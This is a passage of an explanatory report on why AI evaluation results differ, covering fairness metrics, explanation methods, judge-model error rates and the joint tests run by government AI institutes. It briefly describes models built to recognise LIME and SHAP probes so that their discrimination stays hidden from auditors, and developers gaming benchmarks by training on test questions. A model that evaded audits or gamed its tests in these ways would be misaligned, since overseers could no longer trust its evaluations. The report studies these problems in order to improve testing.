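Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, mention the OECD's metric use cases among several collections that differ in detail and coverage. The researchers, from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, propose a worksheet that records the use, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and metrics. They tried it with experts in financial services and expanded the answers into 107 test scenarios. They acknowledge that it is still an open question how similar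 two scenarios must be before their results are comparable.

#### One name, several formulas

Metrics with the same name can be calculated differently. IBM and Holistic AI both use "disparate impact" for a comparison of success rates between groups, but IBM's documentation gives 0 as the best possible score. Holistic AI's *Equality of Outcome metrics* gives 1 as the ideal and 0.8 to 1.2 as the unbiased range. On that scale, a score of 0 would mean that nobody from the disadvantaged group succeeded.

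The comparison group can differ too. Oracle compares each group with everyone else, whereas American employment guidelines compare it with the group that has the highest rate. Suppose three groups of equal size have selection rates of 50%, 35% and 10%. The middle group's rate is 0.70 times the highest group's, which looks like a disadvantage, but 1.17 times the other two groups' combined rate of 30%, so it appears to do well.

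### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The screening tool in the first section had an impact ratio of 0.80. New York City requires employers to report impact ratios in bias audits of hiring tools.

The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies set out in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The screening tool would just satisfy the rule at 0.80, although it failed the 0.90 threshold in the employer's contract.

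The rule is not a complete test of discrimination. Kaye and Dixon (2023) point out in *Risky Analysis*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, that under the guidelines a gap smaller than the rule's threshold may count as adverse impact and a larger one may not. In 2023 the head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law called the rule a check to use at the start of an investigation.

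One reason for caution is that the ratio does not reflect sample size. If an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. Selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. With thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.85 passes even though chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Developers have nevertheless written the 80% threshold into fairness software used outside hiring and outside the United States. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 vendors of automated hiring assessments, three of which explicitly mentioned the rule.

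### Three fairness results from one set of decisions

The impact ratio does not account for whether applicants are qualified. Suppose a vendor tests its tool on two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 400 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B. The tool selects 320 qualified and 30 unqualified people from A, and 160 qualified and 40 unqualified people from B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Comparison |
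|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | Impact ratio of 0.57 |
| True positive rate: share of qualified applicants selected | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | Equal |
| False positive rate: share of unqualified applicants selected | 30 of 600 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | Equal |
| Precision: share of selected applicants who are qualified | 320 of 350 (91%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 11 points apart |

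The tool fails the four-fifths rule because 0.57 is below 0.80. It satisfies equalised odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. It fails predictive parity, which requires precision to be equal across groups. The vendor could correctly advertise that the tool satisfies equalised odds, even as a critic correctly reports that it fails the four-fifths rule.

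These results follow from the different shares of qualified applicants. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then

selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

The selection rate is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35 for A and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 for B. The tool has the same error rates in both groups, but B has fewer qualified people to select and more unqualified people to select by mistake, which lowers B's selection rate and precision.

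#### The impossibility results

Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this conflict is general. The four quantities obey the equation

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never selects an unqualified person. Outside those cases, no tool can satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity when *p* differs between the groups.

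*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. The first of its three conditions is calibration: among people in each group who are given a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% should be qualified. The second is that qualified people should have the same average probability in each group, and the third is that unqualified people should too. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

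Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The developer replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

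The impact ratio creates another conflict. A perfect tool would select exactly the qualified applicants in the example, 40% of A and 20% of B. Its impact ratio would be 0.50, worse than the imperfect tool's 0.57.

To satisfy the four-fifths rule without changing its decisions on A, the tool would have to select at least 280 people from B, 80 more than now. Only 40 qualified people in B remain unselected, so at least 40 of the extra 80 would be unqualified. B's false positive rate would rise to at least 10%, compared with 5% for A. If the tool instead kept its decisions on B and selected fewer people from A, it could select no more than 250. Even if all of them were qualified, A's true positive rate would be 62.5%, compared with 80% for B.

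#### Choosing between the measures

The choice depends partly on how far the employer trusts its records of who is qualified. Suppose managers underrated group B, so the records show 200 qualified applicants when there were really 300. The vendor's report gives a true positive rate of 80% for B, which is 160 of the 200. If the tool also selects 5% of the 100 people the managers misjudged, it selects 165 of the 300, and its real true positive rate for B is 55%. The impact ratio doesn't depend on these records, so biased ratings can't hide a gap in selection rates.

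The impact ratio is also easier to calculate, because an auditor needs only each applicant's group and the tool's decision. The auditor doesn't need to know how well rejected applicants would have done, which employers rarely find out. But an auditor can't tell from a low ratio alone whether the tool overlooks qualified people or reflects a real difference in the applicants' training. An employer might still want to address a difference in training, for example by recruiting more widely.

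Different measures also matter to different people. A qualified applicant has most reason to care about the true positive rate, while a recruiter who reads the tool's shortlist sees its precision. The OECD's entry on equal performance describes how doctors may start to ignore alerts about a group of patients if those alerts are wrong more often. Recruiters could start to discount the tool's recommendations of applicants from group B in the same way.

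Whichever metric an auditor picks, the choice of groups can hide unfairness. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 black men and 100 black women apply, and the tool selects 20 white men, 40 white women, 40 black men and 20 black women. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, white applicants and black applicants, so the impact ratio is 1.0 by both sex and race. But black women and white men are selected at half the rate of the other two groups. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering", and an auditor can detect it only by testing combinations of characteristics.

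*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack, 2024) reviewed 63 publications against the EU's seven principles for trustworthy AI and found that fairness had the most developed metrics. Across all the principles, researchers often didn't explain why they chose a metric or show that they had considered others. The EU's AI Act requires developers of certain high-risk systems to document their choice of metrics.

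### What SHAP and LIME compute

An auditor may also want to know why the tool gave a particular applicant a low score. The catalogue lists two popular methods for this, SHAP and LIME. Both estimate how much each detail about the applicant affected the score. They work with almost any model because they only require sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a tool that scores applicants gives the average applicant 50 points and one applicant, Maria, 60. It considers only her long experience and a gap in her employment. Given only her experience, the tool would give her 70 on average, and given only the gap, 45.

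Adding experience first raises the score by 20, from 50 to 70. Adding it after the gap raises the score by 15, from 45 to 60. SHAP averages the two changes, so Maria's experience contributes +17.5. The gap contributes −7.5, the average of −5 and −10. Together the contributions add up to +10, the difference between her score and the average.

If a tool uses 20 details, there are about a million combinations of them, so SHAP software usually estimates the answer. It also needs the score the tool would give without a particular detail, which it often estimates by filling in values from other applicants. Comparing Maria with graduates instead of experienced workers could therefore change her SHAP result.

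LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) dates from 2016. It creates many slightly altered copies of Maria's application and gets the tool's score for each. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily, and the weights in the sum are the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same score.

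#### Why the explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues tested how often explanation methods agree. They applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which input features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature had raised or lowered the prediction. The data scientists they interviewed had no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations.

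SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose Maria has 20 years' experience and the tool gives no extra credit after ten. SHAP can give her experience a large positive value because it compares her with the average applicant. LIME can give it a weight near zero because a year more or less would make no difference. An auditor who reports only that experience was "important" or "unimportant" leaves out which comparison the method made, and readers need that to interpret the result.

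There is also evidence that a dishonest vendor could exploit these methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases. The models recognised the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and treated those fairly, so the explanations gave race little or no importance.

Honest users can also misunderstand a tool's output. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

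An explanation of a CV-screening tool's decisions is a poor substitute for a fairness test. A penalty for employment gaps can lower women's pass rate even if the tool ignores sex. SHAP would help an auditor find that penalty, but the auditor would need selection rates or error rates to measure its effect on women.

### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 guides, questionnaires, software packages and other initiatives from around the world. They examined 18 in depth, most of them from national governments, and checked whether each used or mentioned SHAP, LIME or fairness software built around the four-fifths rule, all of which researchers had criticised. They reported that "more than 38%" of the 18 did.

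The figure is seven out of 18, or 38.9%, and reclassifying one tool would change it by more than five percentage points. Kaye and Dixon didn't choose the 18 tools at random, so we can't use the figure to estimate how common the problem is worldwide. Even if they had, the plausible range for the share among all such tools would be about 20% to 61%.

The seven tools also differ in how much they rely on SHAP and LIME. Singapore's AI Verify runs SHAP in its software. Chile's standard terms for buying AI only mention LIME as a possible explanation tool. A document from Singapore's financial regulator suggests SHAP or LIME but warns that such techniques may introduce bias. One of the seven is the OECD catalogue itself, which Kaye and Dixon counted as a single tool even though it lists hundreds of them.

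They found 15 catalogue entries that used or recommended one of the methods. This would be less than 2% of the 938 tools counted in 2025, although the catalogue has changed since their review and some of the 15 may have been metrics rather than tools.

*Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, Andrews's article for the privacy association IAPP, goes further than the evidence in reporting that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". Kaye and Dixon counted mentions of the three methods and didn't test whether any tool had led its users to a wrong conclusion, and a guide can reasonably mention SHAP for a suitable task. Kaye and Dixon's more persuasive finding is that several tools included the four-fifths rule without naming it, inside software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360. A user outside the United States might therefore apply an American hiring threshold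 without knowing it.

Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns. She said it could not vet every tool and did not endorse or recommend any. It was working on a way to report problems with an entry.

A reporting system would help only after someone had noticed a fault. Kaye and Dixon wanted catalogue publishers to require better documentation before listing a tool, including its suitable and unsuitable uses, the results of any validation, and who paid for the work. With that information, an auditor could reject an unsuitable metric without first researching its history. Dixon had helped create the OECD catalogue, and the review treats the catalogue's framework as a good basis for these additions.

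### A single trust score or a profile?

A buyer comparing several metrics for each product may prefer a single number. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), a proposal for linking regulation, standards and certification, supports standardised metrics such as a "Fairness Score" because they make results easy to compare. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, says that companies have little reason to do more than the minimum unless good practices produce a signal the market can recognise.

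A small employer may not know what equalised odds means, and a long list of metrics gives a vendor more chances to advertise its best result. Some products in the catalogue already offer a simple grade. TrustedMCP, for example, gives A to D security grades to the connectors that AI agents use to reach other software. It bases each grade on four public checks and lists the first problem to fix.

Fairness is harder to reduce to a number. The tool that selected 35% of group A and 20% of group B could score 57 out of 100 for fairness using the impact ratio, 100 using equalised odds, or 88 using B's precision divided by A's. Averaging the three gives 82, but that number doesn't correspond to any decision the employer has to make.

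Combining different properties adds a choice of weights. Suppose two vendors have these results, each already converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| | Fairness | Accuracy | Privacy | Equal weights | Fairness counts for half | Accuracy counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | 95 | 60 | 85 | 80 | 84 | 75 |
| Vendor 2 | 65 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 76 | 83 |

The vendors tie when the properties have equal weights, and either can win if one property counts for half the total. An average also lets a strength make up for a serious weakness. Vendor 2, for example, could raise its total by improving accuracy even if its treatment of women got slightly worse.

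A profile reports the result of each metric separately. ETSI, a European standards body, published one for the data that developers use to build AI. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* describes its 18 metrics, which cover basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy and each have a formula. The researchers tried them on a US census dataset. About 31% of men in the data were high earners, compared with about 11% of women, a gap that ETSI treats as a warning of bias. The data also failed on privacy, because age, race, sex and country together could single out some individuals. A developer would handle these two problems differently, and an average of all 18 metrics could hide both.

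A weakness of the profile is that someone still has to decide whether the product is good enough. One solution is to set a minimum for every important metric before testing and pass only products that meet them all. If the minimum for fairness were 70, vendor 2 would fail whatever its accuracy. The employer would get a clear answer and could still look up the separate results.

The buyer is often better placed than the vendor to choose those metrics and minimums, because it knows which errors would do the most harm. Kaye and Dixon describe Chilean guidance from 2022 under which the public body buying an AI system decides which fairness metrics are appropriate, though it is supposed to work with the vendor on the final choice.

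## Why two testers get different results from one system

Suppose the employer also wants a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, and has chosen the percentage of unacceptable answers as its metric. Across everything applicants ask, the chatbot's true failure rate is 5%. One testing firm reports 4.45% and another reports 9.5%, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

The two testers may have asked different questions, or asked the same questions in different words or languages. They may have tested different versions of the system, or used different settings, tools or numbers of attempts. They may also have marked the answers differently, collected too few of them, or excluded different answers from the total.

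Much of the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from a network of government AI institutes that began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members include Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan and the EU. Unlike the firms in Singapore's pilot, members have run the same tests on the same systems in parallel.

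### Test cases, prompts and language

A chatbot's failure rate usually varies by topic. Suppose this one gets 2% of routine questions wrong and 17% of questions about visas, and visas make up a fifth of what applicants ask. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 17% = 5%. Even with perfect marking, a tester who asks half their questions about visas will find a failure rate of 9.5% on average, and one who leaves visas out will find 2%.

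The wording around a question can also affect the result. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first joint exercise, in which three institutes gave the model Llama 3.1 405B a reading test called SQuAD2.0. Some of the test's questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always answers will make some answers up. The institutes deliberately used different prompts.

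| Institute | Prompt | Score (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 |
| Britain | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 |

The American team had also spent extra time improving its prompt for this test, so its score better reflects what the model can do with expert help, while the British score is closer to what someone typing a plain request would get. If one vendor reported 82.7 and another 73.3, a buyer could mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between their systems.

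For this reason, the NAAIMES network's guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says that testers should always mark answers in the same way, but that whether they should hold the prompts constant depends on what they want to find out. The vendor of a finished chatbot has already written its instructions, so testers have less to vary than with a bare model.

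Language is another source of difference. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which tested two models with translated prompts in ten languages. The automated marks were fairly similar across languages, with some outliers. Reviewers who knew the languages disagreed with those marks in several of them, especially languages such as Telugu and Farsi, for which models may have had less training data.

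The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved acceptably on 33% to 57% of its tasks, depending on the language. The institutes had translated the tasks and parts of the software tools, and inconsistent translations sometimes broke a tool, so part of that variation comes from the translation rather than the agent. Each figure also comes from a single run of 156 tasks.

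### Versions, settings and tools

The 2024 exercise also included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gaps to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's working and to how long a response it allowed, since a correct solution that runs past the limit can count as wrong. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Software problems had therefore caused most of the original 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the United States. The teams found them only because they could see each other's code, which competing testing firms may be less willing to share.

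A model's name doesn't fully identify what someone tested. NAAIMES warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has stored it at lower numerical precision to save computing power. It advises testers to record the provider and model version, and to check a few results against the developer's published scores before running the full test.

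The same change in settings can affect one system much more than another. In one part of the third exercise, institutes gave two agents hacking puzzles and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one agent's average score on a set of 79 puzzles by about 39%. The second agent's success rate barely changed, possibly because its other settings already ruled out unusual choices. South Korea's institute varied the temperature in a separate set of safety tests and found no significant effect. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can differ between runs because the way a provider groups requests can change the output.

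The institutes also took tools away from the two agents. They were surprised to find no significant effect on success in their main statistical analysis. Agents that had lost their tool for running Python programs usually ran Python through the command line instead. But on the 79 puzzles, one agent used 13 times as many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) for the same result, and the other used 120 times as many. A tester with a tighter token limit could have recorded failures where these institutes saw successes.

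#### One attempt or ten

Suppose the chatbot has a 5% chance of failing on each independent attempt. A tester who asks each question once would report a failure rate of about 5%. A tester who asks each question ten times and counts any bad answer as a failure would report about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The lower figure suits an employer worried about a typical conversation, and the higher one suits an employer worried about someone who keeps trying until the chatbot fails.

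The 40% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the chatbot always fails on the same 5% of questions and never on the rest, ten attempts will still give 5%. Real systems fall between these two cases. With ten attempts at each of the 79 puzzles, one agent solved 45 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did so on 39. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so doubling the attempts to ten added little precision.

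### The judge

So far we have assumed perfect marking, but most testers use a judge model, which misses some bad answers and wrongly flags some good ones. The judge's sensitivity is the share of bad answers it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes.

Suppose two firms test the chatbot on the same 2,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. One firm uses a lenient judge and the other a strict one.

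| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers caught | 70 of 100 (sensitivity 70%) | 95 of 100 (sensitivity 95%) |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 19 of 1,900 (specificity 99%) | 95 of 1,900 (specificity 95%) |
| Total flagged | 89 | 190 |
| Reported failure rate | 4.45% | 9.5% |

Half of the strict judge's flags are false alarms because good answers outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on good answers produces many flags. The lenient judge comes close to the true 5% only because its misses and false alarms happen to offset each other. On a chatbot that failed 20% of the time, the same judge would report 14.8%.

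A reader who knows both error rates can undo the distortion with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the lenient judge, this gives (0.0445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0345 / 0.69 = 5%. For the strict judge, it gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045 / 0.90 = 5%. The two reports therefore agree, but readers can calculate this only if both firms published their judges' error rates.

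To estimate those rates, people have to mark a sample of answers by hand, and the sample must be large when failures are rare. If people mark 200 of the chatbot's answers, they will find only about ten bad ones. A judge that catches seven of those ten could have a true sensitivity from about 40% to 89%. Putting those two values into the formula for the lenient judge gives corrected failure rates of 9% and 4%, respectively. Testers can narrow the range by having people mark more bad answers, including some that the testers deliberately provoke, though these may be easier or harder for a judge to detect than ordinary mistakes.

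Many testers publish only how often the judge agrees with people, which isn't enough to make the correction. In this example, the lenient judge agrees with a perfect human marker on 97.6% of answers and the strict judge on 95%, which is also what a judge would score by passing every answer.

#### How judges compare with people

In the third exercise, one judge model disagreed with human markers about whether an agent had passed in 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For instance, some passed an agent that had started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, while people failed it for going along with the request. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human markers. Error rates measured in English therefore shouldn't be used in the formula for a test in another language.

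Better marking instructions may help. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) broke each task into 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no criteria. For example, they asked whether an agent had disclosed an API key (a kind of software password) in an email, rather than whether it had disclosed "sensitive information". When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's tests and 95.6% in South Korea's. The study used different tasks and models from the third exercise, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the criteria. Agents also met most of the criteria, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

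Narrow criteria can only cover harms that someone thought of in advance. Human markers can also disagree, so the formula corrects the judge towards the opinions of a particular group of people. In the earlier exercises, members of the network disagreed about questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

### How many cases, and of what kind

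Two testers with identical methods will still get different results by chance. If each runs 200 independent cases on a system with a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error of each result is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 200, or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way, so results of 3% and 7% would be unremarkable.

Correcting for the judge's mistakes widens the margin of error, because the formula divides the sampling error by a number below one. The margin grows to more than 4 points for both judges, even if their error rates are known exactly.

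It also matters whether the 200 cases are 200 different questions or 20 questions asked ten times each. Suppose the chatbot always fails on one of the 20 and always gets the other 19 right. The tester would know its failure rate on those 20 questions almost perfectly, but little about how often it fails on other questions.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If a report gives a single margin of error without naming the quantity it applies to, readers cannot tell which claim the tester is making.

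NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. The method separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but they answered repeated questions more consistently when the questions were about tables than when they were about logical arguments. An employer might prefer consistent failures, because it can identify the questions the system gets wrong and send them to a person.

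The method often gives narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it relies on more assumptions about the data. It also accounts only for chance, and a thousand more cases won't correct the bias from a lenient judge or a test set with too many visa questions.

### Two laboratories, twelve shared scenarios

Baek and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether two laboratories would reach the same result. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea agreed on twelve office tasks, such as handling a refund or welcoming a new employee, in which an agent might leak private information. They used the same three agents, judge model and criteria, and ran each task ten times per agent, but each institute built its own testing software. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every correctness and safety criterion.

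| Scenarios written by | Agent | Singapore's laboratory | South Korea's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results differ by no more than five points. In the sixth, agent B on Singapore's scenarios, one laboratory recorded 35 successes out of 60 and the other recorded 21. That gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though a gap this large is more likely to appear among six comparisons than in a single one.

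Agent B was almost perfectly safe in both laboratories, and the difference came from how often it completed the task correctly. The laboratories connected the agents to their tools differently, set different limits on run length, and had the simulated user (another AI model) talk to the agent in different ways. Baek and colleagues did not determine which of these mattered.

Both laboratories nevertheless ranked the three agents in the same order on each set of scenarios. Some of the differences between the agents' scores were small, and the rankings changed on other measures, such as the share of correctness criteria met. Even so, the result supports having one tester examine both vendors' products. If that tester's methods raise or lower every score, the comparison may still be valid, whereas comparing scores from two testers could easily mislead.

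#### Which results to leave out

Part of the remaining difference came from how the laboratories treated unfinished runs. Singapore's laboratory left out 17 of its 180 runs on South Korea's scenarios because the agents had not finished within the limit, while South Korea's laboratory left out none. If we count Singapore's unfinished runs as failures, agent B's score there falls from 36.4% to 33.3%, compared with 31.7% in South Korea, and agent A's falls to 20.0%, the same as in South Korea. Either rule is defensible, since a run may stop because the agent is stuck or because the limit is too short.

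An agent can also look safe because it never got far enough to do harm. If it fails to send an email, it can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score, but reported how many there were. For agent C on South Korea's scenarios, the share marked this way was 2.5% in Singapore's laboratory and 19.1% in South Korea's.

Faulty tests raise a similar problem. One hacking puzzle in the third exercise told agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommend excluding results affected by such mistakes. That is sensible, but a tester who looks for faults only in failed cases will push the score up. Testers could set the exclusion rules before the test and publish the result with and without the excluded cases, so that readers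 can see how much the exclusions matter.

Human markers also leave some cases undecided. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot in which people marked conversations with chatbots. On one question, whether the chatbot had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (NIST, 2025). The violation rate is 29% if the undetermined answers are excluded and 25% if they are included.

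### What guidance can fix

Government bodies have started to write down how testers should make these choices. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guide followed in July and builds on NIST's draft.

Much of the advice addresses the problems above. Before they start, testers should state what they are measuring. They should try out prompts on one part of the data and take the final score from another. They should also check a sample of the judge's marks against human marks, keep full records of the system's answers and the judge's reasoning, and report a margin of error. With those records, a second tester could repeat the work or at least find out why its result differed, as the institutes did with the mathematics problems.

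Two firms that follow the guide could still get different results, because it leaves the number of attempts, the settings and often the prompts to the tester. It doesn't cover red teaming, how to build new tests, how to interpret results or how to test how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and it covers agents only partly. An employer's question about its own chatbot would fall largely outside the guide's scope.

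The institutes also haven't agreed on how to report results. After a meeting in late 2025, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recorded support for report templates but no consensus on how flexible they should be, and listed what testers should share as an open question. By the time UK AISI published *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* in 2026, Canada's institute had proposed openness about aims and methods, except for dangerous material and details that could contaminate a test. A test becomes contaminated when its questions get into a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory instead of ability.

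### Tests built for one use

NIST has put much of its recent effort into tests that fit a particular product. In its plan for the ARIA pilot, NIST (2024) argued that tests with a single correct answer could not assess the harms and impacts of language models, because people use these models in so many different settings.

In the pilot, NIST tested seven applications from five organisations. Each application carried out at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning a trip. NIST used prepared prompts, people who tried to make the applications break their rules, and people who used them as ordinary customers would. It then combined experts' marks and users' opinions into a tree of risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.

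One meal planner scored 6.30 with the prepared prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 with ordinary users, where lower scores are better. A tester who used only the prepared prompts would have rated it much worse than one who observed ordinary users. A travel planner in the same pilot scored best on the prepared prompts, at 0.72, and worst under attack, at 2.88, so no fixed adjustment can convert scores from one kind of test to another. A reader can trace each total down the tree to the separate marks. But NIST warns that comparisons between its example applications "are not meaningful", because each one did a different task.

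In August 2026 NIST went further towards tailoring with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation starts from its objectives and picks "events" and "tools" to test the system. These produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

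In *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the standards body ANSI presents this as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. It could be a good way for the employer to work out what to ask of a chatbot. But as with NIST's risk management framework, two vendors who used it separately would probably run different tests.

### AILuminate and its grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium, takes the opposite approach. Its AILuminate benchmark tests every model with the same kinds of hazardous request, in twelve categories such as violent crime and privacy. MLCommons keeps secret both the official test prompts and the combination of judge models that marks the answers, but releases a separate set of prompts for practice. A firm that runs the practice prompts with another judge, as Moonshot's users can, gets a score but not an official grade.

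In version 1.0, from December 2024, most of the grades compare a system with a reference built from openly available models. "Very good" means less than half as many bad answers as the reference, "good" means between half and one and a half times as many, "fair" means up to three times as many, and "poor" means more than three times as many. "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of fewer than 0.1% bad answers.

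Grades are easier to read than percentages, but they hide differences. If the reference gives bad answers 2% of the time, systems with rates of 1.1% and 2.9% are both "good", though one fails more than twice as often as the other. A system at 0.9% is "very good", though its rate is only 0.2 percentage points lower than that of the system at 1.1%.

Comparing systems with a reference doesn't cancel out the judge's errors, either. The lenient judge from the earlier example would report 2.38% for that reference and 1.62% for the system at 0.9%. The ratio would rise from 0.45 to 0.68, and the system would drop a grade. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of good answers would also keep a system that never failed from being graded "excellent", so the accuracy of MLCommons' own judges matters, especially for the top grade.

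### Shared or tailored tests

AILuminate's results are comparable because every system faces the same test and the same judges. But developers can game such a test by training a model on its questions, or on many similar ones, until the model does better on the test than in use. Even an honest developer may put its effort into what the test measures and neglect the rest. Both of the employer's vendors could have systems that earn "very good" from AILuminate and still give applicants wrong information about visas, which AILuminate doesn't test.

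Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on them. In July 2026, NIST started AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that runs models on data their developers can't see. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests and publish each model's scores with their uncertainty, according to its road map (NIST, 2026). The programme began with three tests and results for one model. It tests models, but not the products that vendors build on them.

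Tailored tests fit the product better than shared ones, and a developer can't train for questions that nobody has written yet. But a vendor that designs or commissions its own test can game it more simply, by choosing questions its product answers well. Who writes the test may therefore matter as much as whether it is shared.

To combine the advantages, the employer could have one firm test both chatbots on the same material, as with the screening tools. The firm might use 1,000 real questions from past applicants, kept secret until the test, with the same judge and exclusion rules for both chatbots. With that many questions, the margin of error on a 5% failure rate falls to about 1.4 percentage points either way, before correcting for the judge's errors. The results still wouldn't be comparable with another employer's.

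If the chatbots run on the vendors' own computers, the questions would not stay secret for long, because the vendors could record them during the test. The employer would need new questions for next year's test, and a change in a chatbot's score could then come from the questions instead of the chatbot. Running the old version of the chatbot on the new questions too, if the vendor still has it, would show how much of the change came from the questions.

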